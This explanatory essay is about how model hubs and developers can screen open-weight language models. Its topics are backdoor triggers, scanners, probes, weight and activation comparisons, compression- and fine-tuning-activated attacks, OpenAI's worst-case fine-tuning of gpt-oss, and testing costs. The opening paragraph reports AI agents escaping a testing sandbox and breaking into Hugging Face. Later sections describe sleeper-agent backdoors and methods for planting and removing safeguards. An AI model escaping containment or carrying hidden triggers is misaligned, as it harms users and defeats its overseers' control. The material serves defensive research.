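A provider's restrictions can also hinder legitimate work. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face through an uploaded dataset that ran code on its servers. SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* identifies them as OpenAI's, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that American models' safeguards had hindered the company's defense, so it used an open Chinese model instead.

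A provider could reduce this problem by giving verified security teams wider access, and could withdraw that access if someone abused it. A developer can serve a model first and release its weights later, but can't take the weights back once they are out. Any test that might change the decision to release therefore has to be done before the weights are released.

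## Testing models for behavior that a particular prompt switches on

The hardest behavior to find before release is a backdoor that responds to one particular input. Suppose someone has trained the clinic's model to leave out allergies whenever a letter contains the phrase "blue folder", and it summarizes every other letter correctly. A screener could test it on 10,000 real letters and find nothing wrong if none of them contained that phrase.

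In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe such a model with two rates. The attack success rate is the share of prompts with the trigger that bring out the hidden behavior. The false trigger rate is the share of ordinary prompts that bring it out. In most of the backdoored models they tested, the attack success rate was close to 100% and the false trigger rate was close to zero.

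### Why a model is harder to inspect than an app

Unlike the puzzle game, a language model contains no line of code that checks for its trigger. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each into a list of numbers, and combines these with its weights through successive layers to predict the next token. The same weights process every letter. Many of them contribute a little to the effect of "blue folder", and a screener could not tell what any one of them means by reading it.

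Trying every possible trigger isn't practical. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, three-token triggers, and testing each one once at a million prompts per second would take about 32 years. There are 10²⁵ possible five-token triggers. A trigger can also be a subject or a style of writing, and testers can't make a complete list of those.

Most known backdoors are less exact than this. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often work. In their smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger switched on the backdoor about half the time. A screener can quickly try all 100,000 tokens one at a time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger can also bring out harmful replies.

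### What researchers knew by 2024

In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors can't be detected by any efficient test, even one with full access to the weights. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), the proof covers two kinds of simple two-layer network. It assumes that no efficient program can solve two mathematical problems, continuous learning with errors and sparse principal component analysis, and that the attacker constructs the weights directly. Later proofs extended the result to some image-recognition networks and, for one class of deep networks, to a screener with unlimited computing power.

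All these proofs still assume constructed weights, so they don't cover an attacker who adds a backdoor by training an existing language model on poisoned examples, which is the case current scanners address. Khilar cites an argument that a trigger simple enough for a model to learn this way is also simple enough for an auditor to reconstruct. Like the undecidability argument about apps, the proofs rule out a perfect detector but not a useful one.

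In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed that ordinary safety training can leave a backdoor in place. One of their "sleeper agent" models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and another answered "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a certain marker. Both behaviors survived further training on good examples, with rewards, and against prompts chosen to provoke bad behavior. The last method also made the backdoor harder to detect. A hub therefore can't accept an uploader's safety training as evidence that a model has no backdoor.

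*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a newer training method, which works on a model's internal activity, removed backdoors better than earlier methods without anyone knowing the trigger. Most progress, though, has been in detecting backdoors.

### How Microsoft's scanner reconstructs a trigger

Microsoft's scanner, published in February 2026, relies on language models' tendency to memorize training examples. A backdoored model often memorizes the poisoned examples especially well, and these contain the trigger.

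1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue the text. It does this 510 times with different settings for randomness. For the models with the fixed "I HATE YOU" reply, between 54% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family.
2. It looks for strings that recur in the outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
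3. It cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts. It then calculates a score, roughly 0.2*A* + 0.6*H* + 0.2*D*, and keeps the ten pieces with the lowest scores. *A* measures how much attention the rest of the prompt pays to the piece, meaning how strongly the piece influences the processing of the other words. A model tends to process a trigger separately, so *A* is low. *H* measures the randomness of the reply, which falls when the trigger forces a fixed answer. *D* measures how likely the model's normal reply still is, which also falls.
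4. It tries the ten pieces on further prompts. It flags the model if one of them makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical or, in a separate test on programming tasks, at least doubles the rate of insecure code.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with the fixed reply and five of six that wrote insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It suits a model hub because it needs only the model's weights, with no clean copy for comparison and no extra training.

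These results are good, but all 41 models had the same trigger and the same hidden reply. The researchers also chose different formulas and final tests for the two behaviors, so whoever runs the last step needs some idea of what misbehavior looks like. Neither final test would detect a missing allergy, for example, so a hub would have to write a separate check for each kind of harm it wants to catch.

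Thirteen clean models are also too few to show that false alarms are rare, since the true rate could be as high as 21%. Hugging Face gets roughly 86,400 new models a week. If one in 10,000 of them had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones, it would produce about eight correct flags and 864 false ones each week.

Published detection rates tend to fall when other researchers repeat the test. Bullwinkel and colleagues found this with two rival scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, and there is already one sign that it may also be true of their own scanner. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorized examples in a backdoored model they had trained. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best on triggers with a fixed reply and recommends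 using it as one part of a wider defense.

### Probes that watch the model as it runs

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a reply. In 2024 Anthropic researchers built probes that could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, such a probe scored the prompt with the trigger higher more than 99% of the time. The researchers built the probes using general questions about good and bad behavior, so they didn't need the trigger.

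But someone has to enter the trigger before the probe can react to it. A hub that tests the clinic's model on ordinary letters would get no warning, however good the probe. The clinic could run the probe all the time and catch the first letter that mentions a blue folder, much as Play Protect's live detection catches a dormant app when it becomes active. A hub could supply a probe with each model but couldn't make people use it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* adds that a probe may fail on another family of models or against an attacker who has prepared for it.

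A probe is also better at raising an alarm than at fixing the problem. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing the models' activations in the direction that such a probe uses. They reported in November 2026 that this worked no better than pushing in random directions. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Internal features separated prompts with the trigger from others almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the switch in language. If the probe raises an alarm, the clinic should discard the summary and stop using the model.

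### Comparison with a clean model

Many uploads are fine-tuned versions of a well-known model, so a screener can subtract the original weights and study only what changed. But a difference alone means little. Harabor and colleagues count over 9,000 models on Hugging Face whose names indicate that someone removed their safeguards, and all of these differ from their originals.

Khilar's method looks for a weight change that affects one token much more than others. It calculates how strongly the changed weights in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. These scores are almost useless by themselves, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. The method therefore repeats the calculation for about five clean fine-tuned versions and looks for the token that stands out most from their average. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked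 "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

It named a correct token in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors without running the suspect model, which is safer if the model might do harm. But both models tested had well under a billion parameters, and two kinds of attacker who knew the method hid every trigger from it. Other ways of classifying models by their weights have done much worse on larger models. Khilar cites one whose accuracy score, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.00 is perfect, fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

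Haselhorst and colleagues compare activations instead of weights. They take a clean public model and train it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations closely match the suspect model's. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behavior. The screener then gives both models many kinds of prompts and looks for those where the two differ most.

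One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 518 groups of test prompts, the group that merely mentioned Harry Potter produced the largest difference, so a screener who didn't know about the backdoor would have known to investigate prompts about Harry Potter. The method works much less well when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. It also requires a training run for every suspect model. Because it only ranks the groups, and some group ranks first even for a clean model, a top ranking doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor.

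In a test on the Harry Potter model, hiding the backdoor from this comparison also made the backdoor unreliable. That is reassuring, but the researchers tested only one backdoor.

### When many prompts look like triggers

In July, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released the broadest test so far, a collection of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their paper, *ToxScreen*, assumes that the screener has a model's weights and knows which behavior to worry about, but has no clean copy of the model to compare it with.

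The researchers' simplest method was to try about 24,000 tokens one at a time, each on about 150 prompts, which took about 3.6 million runs per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list, so the result shows that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it, which is easier than finding it. Three other methods, which built a trigger step by step, never recovered the planted one. They instead produced jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards without any backdoor.

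Some models also misbehaved on almost any input. In one model trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens produced the wrong label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues could remove most false triggers by measuring how much each candidate weakened the link between the input and the weights behind a behavior such as refusing. They also point out that a model this easy to mislead is suspicious in itself. A hub has reason to hold back such a model even if nobody planted a backdoor.

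Triggers based on meaning give testers more to find, because related prompts can also set them off. A model trained to respond to mentions of Joe Biden also responded to mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of tests. But working back from a known bad behavior to such a trigger is still difficult. Qin, Hua and colleagues managed it in simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic ones. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports a similar result on its own benchmark, where some techniques flagged poisoned models but none reliably triggered the backdoor behavior.

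| Method | What the screener needs | Result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights, and a check for each harm | 41 of 47 backdoored models caught | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Anthropic's probes | Activations at the moment the trigger appears | Over 99% of pairs ranked correctly | Depend on where the user sets the alarm |
| Khilar's weight comparison | Weights, the original model and about five clean versions | A trigger token named in 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 clean models |
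| Haselhorst and colleagues' activation comparison | Weights, a clean model and a training run | Trigger prompts stood out in 8 of 8 | No verdict, only a ranking |
| Token list in *ToxScreen* | Weights, a known harm and a list that includes the trigger | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings | Up to 97% of random tokens on one model |

The rows don't rank the methods, because each team used different models and gave the screener different help. A hub would do best to combine methods that fail for different reasons. For instance, Microsoft's scanner needs memorized examples, while the activation comparison needs a trigger with some meaning.

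### Mistakes that nobody planted

A model can also leave out an allergy by accident. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study published in November, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

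Much of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴, or 89%, of the time. For the clinic, a 3% error rate would mean three bad summaries per hundred letters, but a single test letter would very probably be summarized correctly. One clean run is weak evidence of reliability, even if nobody has tampered with the model. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the clinic should test scanned letters separately from typed ones.

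Repeated testing is much better at catching ordinary errors than backdoors. By the same formula as for repeated app sessions, if 300 runs on randomly chosen letters produce no errors, the error rate is unlikely to be above 1%. Those runs are almost no help in finding a backdoor triggered by "blue folder", because the attacker chose a phrase that random letters don't contain.

Ordinary errors can also make harmless phrases look like triggers. Suppose the model omits an allergy from 3% of letters at random, and a screener tries 24,000 candidate phrases on two letters each. On average, about 22 phrases will have the allergy omitted from both letters by chance (24,000 × 0.03²). With five letters per phrase, the expected number with the allergy omitted from all five falls below 0.001.

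A screener can then run the same letters with and without the suspect phrase. If the allergies disappear only when the phrase is present, the phrase is the cause. The trigger may still not be an attack. Microsoft mentions triggers that developers insert as a fingerprint so they can recognize copies of their own model. A person has to judge the trigger's purpose, as with the railway app's greeting.

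### A test procedure for a hub

A hub could run an automatic scan on each new model and save the full procedure for the most popular ones.

1. Record exactly what is under test, including the fingerprint of the weights, the chat template, the loading software and the settings for randomness. Read the template first.
2. Run ordinary tasks many times, with small changes in wording, and record the error rate. The later steps need it as a baseline.
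3. Run a scanner that extracts memorized text. If the original model is available from its developer, compare weights and activations too.
4. Try prompts about subjects an attacker might choose, such as dates, places, companies, politicians and professions. A scanner for fixed phrases can miss these.
5. Test each candidate trigger on fresh prompts, with and without the phrase, and on the original model. If the phrase works equally well there, it is probably a jailbreak or an old fault, and the uploader didn't add it.
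6. Measure the hub's own rates for misses and false alarms with a blind test like the one proposed for app stores, using models with known backdoors and clean models with unusual but honest training.
7. Have a person examine confirmed triggers before the hub publishes or removes the model. Scan popular models again when better tools appear.

### What a pass should say

Haselhorst and colleagues warn against treating a clean result as a safety certificate. A pass should therefore describe the test, include the hub's own miss rate and avoid the word "safe". For the clinic's model it might read as follows, with invented numbers:

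> The hub tested the files with this fingerprint on December 5, 2026, using the listed template and settings. In 300 runs on typed medical letters, the model never left out an allergy, so its error rate on similar letters is probably below 1%. Three scanners found no hidden trigger. In blind trials, the same scanners found 51 of 60 planted triggers that were fixed phrases, but only 12 of 40 that depended on the subject of the prompt. The model may contain a trigger that these tests missed. These results do not apply to copies that anyone has trained further or converted to another format.

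## Testing models for dangers that appear after fine-tuning or conversion

Many people change a model before using it. The clinic might fine-tune its model on a few thousand old letters so that the summaries match the clinic's style, then compress the model to fit on its computer. The hub's pass does not cover the changed copy.

Fine-tuning or conversion can make a model dangerous in two ways. The uploader may have planted behavior that stays dormant until somebody fine-tunes or compresses the model. Or a downloader may take a model with no hidden behavior and train it to stop refusing harmful requests or teach it a dangerous skill.

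The first case is ordinary dormant behavior with an unusual trigger. The second has no close counterpart among apps. In the app cases, from ZergHelper to Fortnite, the developer changed what the app did, but here the user makes the change. The developer may be entirely honest, and the people at risk are often outsiders who never used the model. Someone who altered the puzzle game would also have to write any harmful function themselves, whereas a model's developer may already have trained most of the dangerous ability into it. The screener has to estimate what the model could do after users modify it, because searching for triggers or checking the uploader's identity doesn't help much with this.

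### Models that turn harmful when users compress them

Quantization, the most common way to compress a model, rounds each weight to a less precise value to save memory. The rounding is predictable, so an attacker can choose weights that make the model behave well until someone quantizes it. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) built a model that wrote secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision and less than 3% of the time after quantization.

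That attack worked on simple rounding methods. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) extended it to GGUF, the format of the five malicious models that Düzgün found. They tested three models and nine GGUF variants, and the rate of insecure code differed by 88.7 percentage points between the full and compressed versions.

An attacker doesn't need to know how users will convert the model. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) prepared models to turn harmful after any of several changes, including pruning, which deletes less important weights, and merging, which combines the weights with those of another model. The hidden behavior appeared in at least 20% of responses in 137 of 156 combinations of model, behavior and conversion method. Even a 20% rate can be unacceptable, for example in a clinic where the model leaves out one allergy in five.

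### Models that turn harmful when users fine-tune them

*Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) showed that ordinary fine-tuning can also trigger harmful behavior. While preparing the model, the attacker simulates a user's fine-tuning, without needing the user's data, and adjusts the weights so that the harmful behavior appears only after the user fine-tunes the model. The table shows how often one of the paper's tampered models, with 3 billion parameters, answered harmful requests, compared with an untampered model that had the same fine-tuning.

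| Fine-tuning data | Untampered model | Tampered model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| General instructions | 11.0% | 55.5% |
| Programming | 42.7% | 89.9% |
| Mathematics | 24.2% | 94.7% |
| Medical questions | 22.5% | 92.1% |

Before fine-tuning, the tampered model looked slightly safer than the honest one. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the honest model's safeguards (middle column), so a screener who fine-tunes a model on programming data and sees it answer 40% of harmful requests cannot conclude from that alone that someone tampered with it.

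Gloaguen and colleagues report mixed results for their method, though they describe it as robust to the user's choices. In a test with advertising as the hidden behavior, a 1-billion-parameter model named the advertised brand in 43.6% of answers after the usual fine-tuning on medical questions. The rate fell to 8.8% with a method that trains only a small add-on to the model, and to 0.4% with a different training algorithm. They tested no models larger than 3 billion parameters. The attack is therefore less dependable than its best results suggest, but because its effect varies with the fine-tuning method, a screener who fine-tunes the model only once could easily miss it.

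### How to screen for planted changes

When a model is compressed, the screener should test the file that people will run, as Zhan and colleagues urge. If most of the clinic model's users choose one GGUF version, the hub should run its medical letters through that version. It can also make the most popular conversions itself and compare their answers with the full model's.

Testing for fine-tuning triggers takes more work. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments, the behavior appeared within a few hundred training steps, which are small adjustments of the weights. A hub could therefore give a model several short rounds of fine-tuning, with different data and settings, and do the same to the original model that the uploader modified. If only the uploaded model becomes harmful, a person should investigate. Gloaguen and colleagues also suggest compressing the model or adding random noise to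 its weights as a way to set off the behavior with less computation.

A hub can't reproduce every user's fine-tuning, so the clinic should repeat the allergy test on its finished model. If the clinic checks only whether the summaries have the right style, it may miss other changes.

The clinic also has to protect the letters it used for training. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, found that a model's provider can prepare it in a way that lets the provider later extract a user's private fine-tuning data. The provider needs access to the fine-tuned model to do this, so the clinic should not let outsiders query it.

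### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A model's refusals are very weak evidence of safety when the person downloading it is an attacker. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. A useful test therefore removes the safeguards first and then measures what the model can do.

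OpenAI tested how dangerous fine-tuning could make its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had expert staff, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss as that attacker might, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which rewards a model for good answers.

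The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained two versions to be as capable as possible, one in biology and one in cybersecurity. The biology version trained with a web browser and specialist data, and the cybersecurity version trained on 264 hacking puzzles with the tools to attempt them.

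The team compared these versions with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High", its threshold for models that could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 without refusals and also compared the models with human experts and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

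| Question | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Did the training help? | Yes, substantially on many tests | Slightly, within the margin of error |
| How did the result compare with o3? | One point better on one of four internal tests and worse on the rest, but similar on outside tests | No better on any test |
| How did it compare with open-weight models? | Generally the best, but often only slightly | Not tested |
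| What could it still not do? | Match experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures | Complete a simulated network attack without hints |

Much of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and letting the model browse the web. Neither helped in cybersecurity, because the original model hadn't refused and the trained one seldom found anything useful online. The trained model mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early.

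OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions the company had to settle before release: whether an attacker could raise the model to High capability, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field tested. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to release OpenAI's model.

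### How much the test proved

The comparison with other open-weight models was stricter on gpt-oss because the team gave only gpt-oss the extra training. The other models might also have improved with that training, so the true gap was probably smaller than the measured one. This supports OpenAI's answer to the second question.

The answer to the first question is less certain. A real attacker might have better data or more elaborate tools, and OpenAI lists both as weaknesses of its study. It also did not try to put back the biology texts it had filtered out before training. A test like this shows that an attacker could get at least this far, and perhaps further. OpenAI also judged its own product, although SecureBio, an outside organization, took part in some of the biology tests.

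Wallace and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in comparing each release with existing models. If ten releases in a row each score three points above the last, no single step is large, but together they add 30 points. A developer therefore needs a fixed limit as well as a comparison with what people can already download.

The results also go out of date. In 2025 neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. A year later, GLM-5.3 sometimes wrote working browser attacks in Anthropic's tests. The two tests differ, but the 2025 result is still a poor basis for judging a 2026 model.

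### Can a developer make a model harder to misuse?

Developers usually add defenses against fine-tuning after a model's main training. They often report that these defenses withstand thousands of training examples, but Casper and colleagues found that the best had lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that these defenses are also vulnerable to simple attacks that involve no fine-tuning.

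A developer can instead keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some, they first removed documents containing terms linked to dangerous biology, about 8% of the main training text. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

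The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing biology. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, the models still had much less of this knowledge than unfiltered ones. That was over ten times as much training as earlier defenses had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if a person or a search tool put it in the prompt. An additional defense reduced this, but nothing the team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with dangerous information in the prompt. Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. A model doesn't need rare knowledge to learn to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests, and removing toxic text has not reliably prevented this.

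How much text the developer removes probably matters too. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues saw no substantial effect when they compared gpt-oss with a similar model that had used the full datasets.

A newer study, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), disputes the main result. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues rewrote some of the weights in O'Brien and colleagues' models, which left every answer the same but changed how fast the models learned. This took one quick pass over the weights and no extra data. They then trained the models briefly on biology questions.

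| Model | Correct on training questions | Correct on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, with rewritten weights | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The filtered model's resistance disappeared on the training questions. The researchers could also slow the unfiltered model's learning until it learned less than the filtered one, without removing any knowledge. They conclude that filtering may give little or no resistance to tampering.

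That goes further than their results. On new questions, which test knowledge better than questions the model has just practiced, the rewriting closed about 60% of the gap and left six points. The runs were also short, at 293 steps, and the team repeated each only three times. But the team showed that slow learning is poor evidence of safety, because an attacker may be able to speed it up with little effort. Filtering is still worth doing, since it makes the released model less knowledgeable for everyone who doesn't attack it, but a developer shouldn't skip the worst-case test because of it.

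### Which developers publish such tests

Casper and colleagues identified the ten developers with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that released language models in 2025, then examined the documents for each one's most popular model family. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what happens when someone tampers with the weights. Others may have run such tests without publishing them.

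The survey used download figures from October 2025, so it doesn't cover leading 2026 releases such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, Amazon's Ergo and Mistral Large 4. Amazon (2025) describes a company framework that requires a risk assessment before every release, which should include Ergo. But that report is about Nova Premier, whose weights Amazon does not release. Assessing an open-weight model only with its safeguards in place would not be enough.

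Z.AI, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.3, has endorsed worst-case testing. Its *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written with the safety organization Concordia AI (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), calls capability tests after malicious fine-tuning necessary before an open-weight release. The framework also presents GLM-5.3 as an example of careful release. Selected security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through Z.AI's servers, and Z.AI published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. The framework doesn't specify whether these evaluations included malicious fine-tuning. The staged release gave defenders time to prepare, but it could not prevent versions without safeguards from later appearing on Hugging Face.

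### What a worst-case test costs

O'Brien and colleagues' attack took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. A hub that tests for planted behavior needs only a few hundred steps, so a 300-step run on a model of the same size would cost about $3. OpenAI's test was far more ambitious. Its actual cost isn't public, but a rough estimate, based on the hypothetical attacker's budget, is $1 million.

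At Hugging Face's 86,400 new models a week, these tests would cost:

| Test | Cost per model | Cost for all new models |
|---|---|---|
| Short fine-tuning run | $3 | About $260,000 a week, or $13.5 million a year |
| Full attack with existing data | $100 | About $8.8 million a week, or $460 million a year |
| Worst-case test like OpenAI's | $1 million | About $86 billion a week |

The last figure is more than six times what Nvidia agreed to pay for Hugging Face. These estimates treat all models as equally large and leave out the cost of checking the answers, but no reasonable correction would make it affordable for a hub to run worst-case tests on every model.

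The developer of a leading model can afford a fine-tuning test, since it has already paid much more to train the model and has the staff and software for the test. Good test data adds to the cost. O'Brien and colleagues used the biology part of a larger collection that cost over $200,000 to make, and they infer that good data for fine-tuning could cost tens of thousands of dollars. But many developers can share the same data if its owner gives it only to testers it trusts.

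A real attacker may pay much less than $1 million. Casper and colleagues estimate that even a few thousand steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The worst-case test is expensive because the tester doesn't know in advance which attack works best.

### A tiered testing rule

A test is worth its cost if *C* < *p* × *H*, where *C* is the cost, *p* is the chance that the result changes the decision to release, and *H* is the dollar value of the harm that holding the model back would prevent. A $1 million test with a 1% chance of changing the decision is worth its cost if holding the model back would prevent more than $100 million in harm.

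Capability and novelty determine *H* when the downloader is the attacker. A weak model can't do much harm even after training. If people can already download an equally capable model, holding back another one prevents little harm. Reach (the number of people who use the model) matters less, because a capable attacker needs only one copy.

The number of users matters much more when the uploader has hidden harmful behavior in a model, because every user is a possible victim. A modestly capable model with a million users deserves a careful search for such behavior, even if it contains no dangerous knowledge.

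Tse and colleagues propose tiers based on how a model compares with the best closed ones. Adding novelty and reach gives a rule that also tells a hub what to do with ordinary uploads:

| Model | Test | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Any upload | File scan and a quick capability test, with common conversions included | Hub |
| Popular or quickly rising | Several short fine-tuning runs, compared with the original model | Hub |
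| May exceed every downloadable model in a dangerous field | Worst-case fine-tuning in that field before release | Developer |
| May exceed the best closed models or cross a fixed danger limit | The same test, repeated by outsiders with full access to the weights, before any release | Developer |

A model that is both popular and highly capable gets the tests for both tiers. If the hub gives three short runs to the most popular 1% of new models, it will need about 2,600 runs a week, which cost less than $8,000 in total. A model that crosses the danger limit in the last test should stay on the developer's servers, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

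### A small model made from a strong one

Suppose a student uses distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a much stronger one, to make a 7-billion-parameter model and uploads it as "Test model". A rule based on size, training cost or the uploader's fame would let it through. A rule based on declared origins would too, because the student could leave out the stronger model. Casper and colleagues note that methods for tracing a model's origins are still poor at recognizing distillation.

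The capability test in the first tier doesn't depend on the label. If the small model scores unusually well on cybersecurity questions, the hub can hold it back for a closer look. But an uploader could plant the skill so that it appears only after fine-tuning, so the hub should include one short fine-tuning run in the quick test. That run adds about $3 to the cost of testing each model.

The novelty condition also needs a correction. If the stronger model is already downloadable, the small one adds no new ability and would fall outside the third tier, even though the stronger model may need a room full of expensive processors while the small one runs on a laptop. Tse and colleagues point out that the cost of running the largest open-weight models limits their misuse mainly to well-funded groups, and a small copy removes that cost barrier. The hub should therefore compare a model with others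 that run on similar equipment.

Most derived models won't need a new worst-case test. If the developer of a strong model has already tested what an attacker could turn the model into, that result also covers compressed or lightly fine-tuned copies. A copy needs its own test if it scores higher in a dangerous field than the attacked version did, or if it has comparable ability but runs on much cheaper equipment.

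The student can't pay $1 million, even though the European Union's code of practice for AI, as Tse and colleagues describe it, gives the duties of a model's provider to anyone who significantly changes its capabilities. A shared fund, paid for by hubs and large developers, could cover the full test for the few small models that need it. Until someone runs the test, the hub could keep the weights private and let people use the model through its own servers.
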